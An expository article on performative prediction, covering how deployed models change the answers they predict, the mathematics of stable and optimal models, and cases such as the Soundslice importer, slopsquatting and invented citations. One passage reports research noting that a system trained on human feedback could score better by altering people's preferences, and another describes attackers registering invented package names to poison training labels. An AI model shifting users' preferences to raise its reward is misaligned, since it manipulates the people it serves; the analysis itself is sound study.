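# When a Deployed Model's Outputs Change What Counts as Correct

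## Why the correct answer can depend on the model

A machine learning model learns from examples that pair an input with a correct answer, and its developers then test it on more examples of the same kind. This assumes that the model's outputs don't change the correct answers. The assumption holds for arithmetic, but people act on a traffic forecast, a credit score or a piece of advice, and their actions can change which answer is correct. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that causally affects the thing it predicts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) includes election polls, epidemic forecasts, online recommendations, chatbots and AI assistants among its examples.

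The usual example is a traffic jam. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) imagine a navigation service at the end of a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so the service estimates a shorter driving time for a smaller cross-country road and recommends it. Much of the crowd takes the advice, the small road fills up, and it is no longer the fastest way home.

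Suppose the small road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars, and 3,000 drivers want to leave. If the app displays 10 minutes, all 3,000 take the small road and the drive takes 40. If the app displays 40 minutes, nobody takes the small road, and a lone car would get through in 10. If the number of drivers who take it falls steadily as the displayed time rises from 10 to 40 minutes, a display of *t* minutes produces a drive of 50 − *t* minutes. The question "How long will the small road take tonight?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies what the app will display.

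### What can move after release

The *target* is the distribution of answers that count as correct for a given input. It is a distribution because one question can have several good answers and because outcomes depend partly on chance. The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs and correct answers in the model's training data. The *deployment distribution* is the mix that occurs once the model is in use. A target is *model-dependent* if it would have been different had the developer deployed another model, or none.

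After a model is released, its inputs can change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a hospital triage model that alters which patients come in and when, while the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The relation between input and correct answer can also change, which they call concept shift. The paper's example is a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. If a high-risk score leads to extra care and the care works, patients with the same record become less likely to be readmitted.

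A change in the standard by which people judge answers is a separate case, although it is formally concept shift too, since the same input now has a different correct label. A hospital whose patients respond to its model can still count who came back, but when the correct answer is whatever people approve of, there is no such count to check against if their approval shifts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, noted that a system that learns from human feedback could score better by altering people's preferences.

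Monitoring the inputs will not catch all of this. *Concept drift* is the general name for change over time in the process that generates the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports simulations in which drift in the target reduced a model's accuracy while the inputs looked unchanged.

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Krueger and colleagues contrast two road-safety systems. One learned to predict crashes from summer data and must now predict them in snow, a change it did not cause. The other warns drivers of an imminent collision, and when it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Krueger and colleagues call a shift that the algorithm itself causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) makes much the same distinction between "performative" and "intrinsic" drift, and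 notes that one system can have both. A readmission model has both when the population it serves is getting older and its scores are changing who receives care.

It is hard to tell whether a deployed model caused a shift in the data or something else did, because that depends on what would have happened under a different model. A log of past trips, for example, doesn't show which trips people would have taken with another app. The cause still matters for choosing a fix. If winter caused the shift, a crash predictor retrained on winter data will fit the new conditions. If the model caused it, the replacement may cause another shift, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the developer may soon need to retrain again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the field's founding paper, gets its results by assuming that the deployed model alone determines the distribution.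 Perdomo and colleagues made this simplification deliberately, because they thought that research on drift from every possible source had struggled to agree even on an objective.

### From sums to moral judgements

Tasks differ in what determines the correct answer. Whichever model is deployed, the product of 17 and 23 is 391, and West Germany won the 1954 World Cup. A model could spread a false belief about that final, and the error might even end up in the answer key of a carelessly made benchmark, but the result of the match would stay the same.

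Whether a patient returns to hospital next month depends on the illness and on what the staff do after they see a medical forecast, but everyone can eventually check whether the patient returned. Facts about products are less fixed than they seem. Whether a program can open a certain type of file depends today on its code, but if an assistant wrongly tells enough customers that it can, the maker may decide to add the feature, which would make the assistant's answer correct.

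Readers, rather than any later event, decide whether prose is good, and their taste comes partly from what they read, which can include text from models. Whether a model can also change the correct answer to a moral question is disputed. Someone who thinks that moral truths hold regardless of what anybody believes will deny that it can. But developers have to get their labels from people, so if conversations with a model change those people's minds, the answers that count as correct in training and testing change too, whether or not the moral truth does.

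This ordering is rough, and individual cases may not follow it. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the prediction may change the patient's outcome much more than a chatbot changes anyone's taste in prose.

A task is nontrivial when two models that someone might realistically deploy would lead to different correct answers for the same input. In the formal theory, a task is trivial when the distribution map (the function from a deployed model to the data it brings about) is constant. Whether a task is trivial depends largely on how people use the model, so it can't be determined from the wording of the question alone. For example, a travel-time estimate has no effect on traffic if it stays in a researcher's notebook and affects only one car if a single driver sees it in an app, but it can jam a road if it appears on most of the phones in a car park.

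### The loop

The influence travels in four steps:

1. The model produces an output. The app recommends the small road.
2. People respond. Drivers leaving the concert take it.
3. The target changes. The correct travel time for the small road is now 40 minutes, where it would have been 10.
4. The changed world supplies new data. Phones in the cars record the slow trips, and developers use the records to train the next model or to score the current one.

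An output is *self-negating* if it becomes less accurate when people believe or act on it, like the road recommendation, or the readmission score when the extra care works. It is *self-fulfilling* if it becomes more accurate when people believe or act on it. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a model predicts whether a patient will die, and a high score can persuade doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the patient dies. Hospital records are misleading for both the readmission and mortality models. The readmission model looks worse than it was because the patients it flagged stayed well, while the mortality model looks accurate and nobody learns which patients would have lived with treatment.

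A prediction that pushes the outcome in the predicted direction can also push it too far. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost makes default more likely. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The higher rate brings the actual risk closer to the model's estimate if that estimate was too high, but raises the risk above the estimate if it was initially right. Kehrenberg and colleagues accordingly say, in retelling the example, that the model underestimates the risk.

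Sometimes people use a model in order to change the outcomes it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, some of those students graduate and the predictions turn out to be wrong. The district wants this result, but it makes it hard to tell whether the model is any good.

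The fourth step is optional. Even if a model is never retrained, its outputs can keep changing in response to their own effects, as long as its inputs include the current state of the world. In the small-road example, suppose an app shows each new wave of 3,000 drivers the last measured travel time. It will display 10 minutes, then 40, then 10 again, for as long as the waves keep coming.

More serious traffic models behave in related ways. In *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020), traffic densities can oscillate when drivers respond to congestion by changing route at the next junction. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) attributes such problems to delay, because the travel times that drivers see are already out of date and don't account for what other drivers are about to do. In that model, this kind of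 congestion disappears if only a fraction of drivers have the information. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, found that traffic in their model settles down, but sometimes into a state where only part of it gets through and the rest queues at the origin. They tie this to the share of drivers who use the apps. These mathematical results establish that recommendations can cause such problems without any retraining, but not how often this happens on real roads.

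### Why this is not just Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. (Statements of the law often call that goal a "target", but this is not the target of a prediction.) Some cases of performative prediction fit the law well. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe borrowers who rearrange their finances to improve their score from a credit model, and a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books at home. In both cases somebody changes a feature to get a better output, and the feature loses its connection with what made it informative; the family may never open the new books, for example.

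The drivers on the small road want to get home and don't care what the app predicts about them. The road really is slower, so travel time hasn't stopped tracking some deeper quantity that it stood in for. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the route example to make the point that the environment can change in response to a predictor without anyone manipulating a measure.

The same system can show both effects. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who games a readmission model by exaggerating symptoms to get the follow-up care that comes with a high-risk score. A patient who gets the care and stays healthy also changes the data, but without gaming the model. Perdomo and colleagues treat the gaming of a classifier, which the literature calls *strategic classification*, as a special case of their framework. The distinction matters in practice because a bank can look for financial features that are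 harder to fake, but doing the same for the traffic model would not reduce congestion on the road.

### Earlier work in economics and sociology

Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning existed. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his reason, which was that a forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity and so change the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton named one form of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, withdraw their money, and thereby ruin it. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton's definition is narrower than most later usage,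 because the prophecy has to start out false and become true through the behaviour it provokes. He saw that this makes the error hard to correct, since the prophet can point to events as proof. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself, in a footnote.

Morgenstern's conclusion turned out to be too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones. The same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. They found that some public prediction will come true if the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. On the small road, a forecast of 25 minutes comes true because it leads 1,500 drivers to take the road, and with that many drivers the trip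 takes 25 minutes. But the forecaster may never learn enough to find such a prediction, as Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, because doing so requires knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Machine learning theory largely ignored this problem until Perdomo and colleagues took it up in a different form. The economists had in mind one central forecast of an aggregate such as a price, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction for each borrower or patient. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the causal power to those individual predictions, whose effects add up across the population.

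## The mathematics of a target that moves with the model

Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a published forecast could come true. A model that makes many separate predictions rarely gets all of them right, so Perdomo and colleagues asked for something weaker, a model that, once deployed, does at least as well as any other would on the resulting data.

### Two meanings of "best"

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the data that follow from the model's use. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty that depends on what actually happened. The *performative risk* of a model is its average penalty on the data that it brings about itself:

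PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula, in the loss and in the data distribution, whereas in ordinary learning theory they appear only in the loss. A developer can therefore lower the risk by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by shifting the data to a distribution where a smaller loss is possible, which they call steering.

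A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of all models on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that the model itself would produce.

A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, and seeing whether a new model fitted to that data does any better. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that there is no such test for optimality, because the developer would have to know how the world would have responded to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist.

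### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, but a bank is easier to follow. Half of the applicants have a good credit record (x = +1) and half a poor one (x = −1). The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + βθ)x, where μ is the stable signal, the part of the target that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the feedback strength, how far the true probability moves when the predicted probability moves by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues write ε for β.) A positive β fits a bank that charges people more when it expects them to default.

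Take μ = 0.1 and β = 0.25. If the bank predicts 50% for everybody (θ = 0), 60% of the applicants with good records repay and 40% of the others do. Under squared loss the best prediction for each group is its actual repayment rate, so retraining replaces θ with μ + βθ. Starting from 0, the bank gets 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap. The sequence stops moving where θ = μ + βθ, which gives the stable point

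θ = μ/(1 − β) = 0.133

At that point the bank predicts that 63.3% of applicants with good records will repay, and 63.3% do.

To find the optimum, split the loss into two parts. If the true probability is p and the prediction is f, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability. With a = μ + βθ, the total for either group is

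1/4 − a² + (a − θ)² = 1/4 − 2aθ + θ²

and putting in the value of a gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2β)θ²

When β is below 1/2, this curve is U-shaped and its lowest point is at θ = μ/(1 − 2β), which is 0.2.

| θ | Predicted repayment, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Loss from chance | Loss from wrong probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
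| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model is wrong about everyone because it overstates the signal, using 0.2 when the true value is 0.15. The overstatement pushes both groups' repayment rates further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. This lowers the loss in the chance column by 0.0047 and raises the loss in the next column by 0.0025. Part of the reduction comes from making applicants with poor records less likely to repay, since 35% of them repay under the optimal model, compared with 36.7% under the stable one. The model is optimal only in that it minimizes the bank's prediction loss.

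Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The coin example shows that this no longer holds once the forecast does affect the outcome.

The optimum would also be hard to find by ordinary testing. Suppose the bank has settled at θ = 0.133 and tests the model with θ = 0.2 on its existing records. The loss rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367. It falls to 0.2300 only after the bank deploys the model and applicants respond. If the bank then retrains as usual, θ moves to 0.15, then 0.1375, and gradually returns to 0.133.

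With negative feedback, the best model understates the signal instead of overstating it, because a confident prediction would weaken the signal it predicts. At β = −0.25, the stable point is 0.08 and the optimum is 0.067, where the true signal is 0.083.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining worked for the coin because every round shrank the distance to the stable point by the same factor. Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives general conditions under which this happens, in terms of three numbers.

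The distribution map has *sensitivity* β if two models whose parameters lie a distance d apart produce data distributions at most βd apart in earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of soil, this is the smallest average distance the soil must be carried to turn one heap into the other. For the coin, the sensitivity equals the feedback strength, so β denotes both.

*Strong convexity* requires the loss on any example to be bowl-shaped when plotted against the parameters, and γ is the bowl's minimum curvature. *Smoothness* requires the slope of the loss to change by at most L when an example or a parameter changes by one unit.

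The theorem is that if β < γ/L, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most βL/γ.

Suppose two deployed models differ by d. Their data then differ by at most βd, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most Lβd at any point. If the losses have curvature γ, a change of that size in the slope can shift the minimum by at most Lβd/γ. Retraining puts each new model at the minimum of its average loss, so the new models are closer together than the old ones whenever βL/γ is less than 1. Repeated retraining then converges to the same point from any starting model. In the coin example, γ and L are both 2, so the factor is β = 1/4, as in the calculation above.

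Developers often adjust a model slightly instead of refitting it from scratch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why that can work too. Below the same threshold, a gradient step computed on current data always points within 90 degrees of the step computed on data from the stable point.

The small road from the concert, where a display of *t* minutes led to a drive of 50 − *t*, is exactly on the threshold, which is why the app that showed the last measured time never settled. If the road were wider, so that every 100 cars added only half a minute, the drive would take 30 − *t*/2 minutes, and the app would display 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25 and so on, approaching 20. If the road were narrower, so that every 100 cars added two minutes, the drive would take 90 − 2*t*. A display of 30 would then produce a 30-minute drive, but an app that started at 29 would next show 32, 26, 38 and 14, and the road would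 eventually alternate between empty and full.

A stable point can exist even where retraining won't find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite sensitivity, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable point becomes PPAD-hard when βL/γ is barely above 1. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This result applies to single models, and Farina and Perdomo avoid it in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) by letting the developer choose at random among past models.

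The other conditions matter as well, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of them is missing:

- **No strong convexity.** Let the loss be *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome *y* be βθ. The loss is now a straight slope, so the best reply is always at one end. If the deployed θ is even slightly positive, retraining gives −1, then +1, then −1. The only stable point is 0, and no β above zero, however tiny, is small enough to make retraining reach it.
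- **No smoothness.** A slight shift in the data can turn the slope abruptly, and the bottom of the bowl jumps.
- **No limit on sensitivity.** Let the outcome be 1 if θ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Under squared loss a deployed 0 calls for a 1 and a deployed 1 calls for a 0, so there is no stable point at all.

These are toy cases, but Farina and Perdomo argue that the conditions often fail in practice. Squared loss and log loss, the two most common in machine learning, are not strongly convex example by example. One borrower's record can't determine all the parameters of a twenty-parameter model, so the loss on that record is flat in every direction that leaves that borrower's prediction unchanged. Developers can add a penalty on large parameters to supply the missing curvature, but they are then solving a slightly different problem. Jumps arise wherever someone acts on a cutoff. If a school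 offers help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some number, a tiny change in the model can decide whether a student near that number gets help.

### How good is a stable point?

Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss changes by at most L_z when an example changes by one unit, every stable point lies within 2L_zβ/γ of every optimum. This bound approaches zero as the feedback weakens to zero. It is loose, though. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5, while the true distance is 0.067.

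Being close to the optimal parameters also doesn't guarantee a low loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and the coin example shows how bad this can get. Suppose μ = 0, so that credit records carry no information, and β = 0.75, which is still below the convergence threshold of 1. θ ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so that the predictions remain probabilities. The performative risk is then 1/4 − θ²/2. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to 0. At that point the bank predicts 50% for everyone, 50% repay, and the loss is 0.25, the highest of any model in the range.

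The best model has θ = 1/2. It predicts that everyone with a good record will repay and nobody else will. In fact, 87.5% of people with good records and 12.5% of the others repay, so the loss is 0.125. The model with θ = −1/2 does equally well with the groups swapped. The records did not predict repayment until the bank started using them, so the "optimal" model creates the difference it predicts. One might well prefer the stable model despite its high loss.

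For the coin, this reversal begins at β = 1/2, half the level at which retraining stops converging. A developer could therefore see retraining converge, find the predictions perfectly calibrated, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, raises the same concern about predictors whose forecasts no efficient test can tell apart from the outcomes they shape. Such predictors can still be of little value.

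### More than one stable point

There is only one stable point below the threshold, but there may be several above it, in which case the starting model matters. Suppose that an app forecasts what share of its users will visit a night market, and that people like a crowd. If the forecast is 40% or less, 20% go, and if it is 60% or more, 80% go. Between those forecasts, attendance rises three percentage points for each point the forecast rises.

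Turnout forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would each come true. If the app starts by forecasting 45%, only 35% turn up, and retraining lowers the forecast until it settles at 20%. If it starts at 55%, it settles at 80%. A forecast of exactly 50% would stay there, but after even the slightest error, retraining moves the forecast further away. Once the forecast has settled at 20%, no amount of data from the quiet market would show that a busy one was possible.

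Dong and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study the general case, mapping out which starting models lead to which outcome under retraining. Most earlier work looked for conditions under which retraining reaches the same outcome from any starting model. If two companies with the same data, method and customers started from different models, they could also end up with different models, each correct about the customer behavior it had helped to produce.

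### Targets that respond slowly or remember

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. But people take time to respond to a new model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces D(θ) with a transition map, which takes the deployed model and the current state of the population and returns the next state. In one of the paper's examples, a share δ of the new data comes from responses to the current model, and the rest carries over from the previous round.

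Applying this to the coin example with δ = 1/2 leaves the stable point at 0.133, but retraining now closes three eighths of the gap per round instead of three quarters. A slow response also makes short trials misleading. If the bank switches from the stable model to the optimal one, its loss rises from 0.2322 to 0.2333 in the first round, then falls to 0.2317 in the second and continues towards 0.2300. A bank that judged the new model after one round would reject it. Brown and colleagues therefore define the optimal model by its loss after the population has stopped changing in response to it.

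Memory can also prevent convergence. If the next state depends on both the last state and the model, each with sensitivity β, the condition for convergence tightens from βL/γ < 1 to β(1 + L/γ) < 1. Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary. In their example, the outcome is 1, plus β times the last outcome, plus β times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2β times the one before. At β = 0.4, the outcomes tend to 5. At β = 0.6, they run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing, although retraining would converge at this β if the population had no memory.

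One remedy is to keep each model in place until the population has caught up. Brown and colleagues simulated this with the credit records of 18,357 people, copied into three groups. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Waiting meant less retraining but took longer overall. The researchers had guessed that waiting would also be fairer to the slower groups, but it made little difference. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

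Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the data at each moment as partly a response to the model and partly the result of outside drift. Because the model affects only part of the data, the feedback is weaker and retraining converges faster. But the drift also moves the stable point, so a developer can at best follow it closely.

### Learning from a sample that reacts

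Most of these results assume that the developer sees the whole distribution. In practice a developer has only a sample, and the people in it may react to predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) work out how well a model's performance on such a sample indicates its performance in the population.

A company might test a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The model then does well in the test and badly on the rest of the population. Since nobody knows in advance how people will react, a guarantee about the model's performance has to allow for this case.

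The resulting error bounds depend heavily on m/n, the share of the sample whose data change after the predictions go out. The bounds weaken as this share grows, which Rodemann and colleagues describe as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, an employment agency that uses risk scores to send more people to training courses may help more of them, but it learns less about how the scores would do on new clients.

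Rodemann and colleagues apply the bounds to German labour market records, as an illustration only. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. The people whose features changed account for 0.29 of that bound, and ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01. The guarantee is weak, given that a forecaster who predicts 50% for everybody has a log loss of 0.69. The records also contain no predictions, and no model was deployed, so the 1,816 changes are a stand-in for people's responses to a model.

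They advise keeping the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate how strongly people respond. This gives the tightest guarantee but not necessarily the best model. In the coin example, the first model has a loss of 0.2350, and retraining lowers it.

### Which assumptions suit a language model

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory with logistic regression on credit data, but most of the assumptions that suit such a model are doubtful for a language model. A neural network's loss is not a bowl-shaped function of its parameters. The distance between two sets of parameters is also a poor measure of how differently the models behave, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the behaviour.

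*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) fixes part of this by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how influence works, since people respond to what they read, and it removes the requirement that the loss be convex in the parameters. The data must still respond smoothly to the predictions, which is a stronger assumption about the population than the original one. The paper also deals with classification, whereas a chatbot user sees one answer drawn from a vast number of possible texts, and a small change in probabilities can decide whether that answer is yes or no.

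The required sample sizes are also impractically large. In Perdomo and colleagues' analysis of retraining on finite samples, the number of examples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of variables in each example. With ten variables, a sensitivity of 1 and a desired precision of 0.1, each round needs on the order of ten billion examples. This is a worst-case figure, and real problems usually need fewer, but a page of text has far more than ten variables.

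Memory is hard to rule out when old model outputs stay online and go into later training sets. The stateful theory allows for it, but Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the world doesn't react too strongly.

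Companies do not act alone, and Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier condition for several developers who retrain side by side. The squares of their individual ratios βL/γ must add up to less than 1. If all the ratios are equal, each must stay below 1/2 with four developers and below 1/10 with a hundred.

Everything so far also assumes that β is known, but data from a single deployed model can't reveal it. At the coin's stable point the bank observes a signal of 0.133, which fits both a stable signal of 0.1 with feedback of 0.25 and a stable signal of 0.133 with no feedback. A second deployment can distinguish the two. If θ = 0 gives a signal of 0.1 and θ = 0.1 gives 0.125, then β is 0.25. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which extends the theory to language models that train on their own outputs, likewise treats estimating this sensitivity as a key step towards valid confidence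 regions. The comparison is much harder for a chatbot, because successive versions differ in thousands of ways and users change between releases for reasons unrelated to the model.

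## Outputs that become true or false because people act on them

Estimating β for a whole chatbot is hard, but the effect of a single output is sometimes easy to trace. In a few cases, the people involved recorded how a model's statement changed the fact it was about.

### The Soundslice importer

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in its error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a simple guitar notation typed with ordinary keyboard characters, which the scanner couldn't read. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there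 to hear it played. Soundslice had never had this feature or, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, advertised it.

The company now had a steady stream of new users who expected something it didn't offer. It considered posting disclaimers but built the importer instead, and changed the text in its scanning system to tell people about it. By July 2025 ChatGPT's claim was true. The case fits even Merton's narrow definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the claim started out false. Holovaty was happy to add a useful tool but felt that the company had been forced to do so because of misinformation.

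Suppose a test had included the question "Can Soundslice import ASCII tablature?" The correct answer was no in the spring of 2025 and became yes when Soundslice released its importer. Graders using the spring answer key would now mark accurate models wrong. If they updated the key, a model trained on older data would lose marks for an answer that used to be right.

Putting a date on the question solves that problem but leaves out ChatGPT's part in the change. If ChatGPT had always answered "no", nobody would have uploaded the screenshots. Holovaty writes that an importer was near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, so "no" would probably still have been correct in July. Either answer, given consistently, would have ended up correct, like the forecasts of a quiet or a busy night market. But "yes" was wrong for months first, and users who believed it wasted time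 on failed uploads. An evaluator who waited until July and credited ChatGPT would be rewarding a made-up answer that someone else had later made true. It makes more sense to mark each answer against the facts on the day the model gave it, and to record separately that the answer later changed those facts.

At the database company Instant, the command `tx.update` originally both created and changed records. Language models kept writing `tx.create`, which didn't exist, so the company added it. In *Gaslight-driven development*, Niki sees some value in this, because models have been trained on so many other interfaces that they suggest what most developers would try first. Developers who make the same wrong guess tend to blame themselves and read the documentation, so the company may never hear about it.

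Steve Yegge's Beads is a tool that coding agents operate by typing commands. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Yegge describes adding whatever commands he saw agents try, until nearly every guess was correct. Models' scores on a test of Beads commands would have risen over those months even if the models had not changed.

All three anecdotes come from developers who added the feature. Developers who ignore an invented feature have little reason to write about it, so these cases can't show how often invented features become real.

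### Invented packages and references

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register one of these nonexistent names, publish malware under it, and wait for a model to recommend it to someone else. This is called *slopsquatting*.

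In April 2026, Churilov asked each of five models nearly 40,000 programming questions (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The 2024 study that Churilov was repeating found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In November, Churilov looked up the 2,282 invented names in the live registries. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One had carried malware, one was an empty package, and one was a placeholder to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

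Even 1.1% may overstate the models' influence, because people might have chosen some of these names anyway. A list of the names that all five models had invented was accidentally published at the end of April, which provided a partial test of whether attention to the names matters. Someone registered one of the 104 names that remained on the list after corrections, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the groups were small, so the test was likely to detect only a large effect.

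Registering a name the model invented makes the install command work, but it doesn't make the model's advice good, because the code it downloads may do something quite different from what the model described. A grader who checks only whether the name exists today would mark the old answer correct. Earlier versions of Churilov's study had the opposite problem. They checked names against lists from 2025, so packages that appeared between the lists and the test counted as inventions. The latest version compares dates and counts a name as invented if its package appeared only after the model's answer. The same rule makes sense for Soundslice.

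Churilov also points out that attackers could undermine one method for training models to stop inventing packages. The method uses the registry to label package names as valid or invented. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, its label changes from "invented" to "valid", and the method would no longer discourage the model from recommending it.

An invented reference can come to look real even if nobody writes the missing paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers against scholarly databases. They counted only the rise in unmatched references above the level before ChatGPT, because formatting errors and obscure sources had already caused some references to fail to match. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming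 the trend up to August continued. In August the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

Many of these references remain after review. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that they could not link to any real publication, so an author who looks up an invented reference may find it listed. Even Zhao and colleagues' check accepts a reference if Google Scholar consistently shows the same title cited in several papers, so an invented reference could pass if enough authors copied it. The paper still would not exist, and the answer "this paper exists" would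 still be false, but a grader who relies on Google Scholar would start to mark it as true.

The evidence is thinner for forecasts that move markets. Fybish and Susnjak give stock-price predictions that influence trading as an example, but don't measure the effect. Whether such a forecast becomes more or less accurate when people act on it also depends on what it predicts. Suppose a share costs $100 and a widely trusted model forecasts a price of $110 next month. Traders who believe this buy the share now, and the price quickly rises to about $110, so the forecast has helped make itself true. If the model had instead forecast that anyone who buys now will earn 10%, the same buying would have made the forecast false for all but the first few buyers, because the rest would have paid close to $110.

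### When the outcome depends on the prediction

A simple formal description of this channel comes from Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. A person has features *x*, such as a credit record or school grades, and a model makes a prediction *ŷ* about that person. A yes-or-no outcome, such as default or graduation, then happens with probability

p*(x, ŷ)

This is *outcome performativity*, in which the outcome depends on both the person's features, *x*, and the prediction. In an ordinary prediction problem, the probability of the outcome depends on *x* alone.

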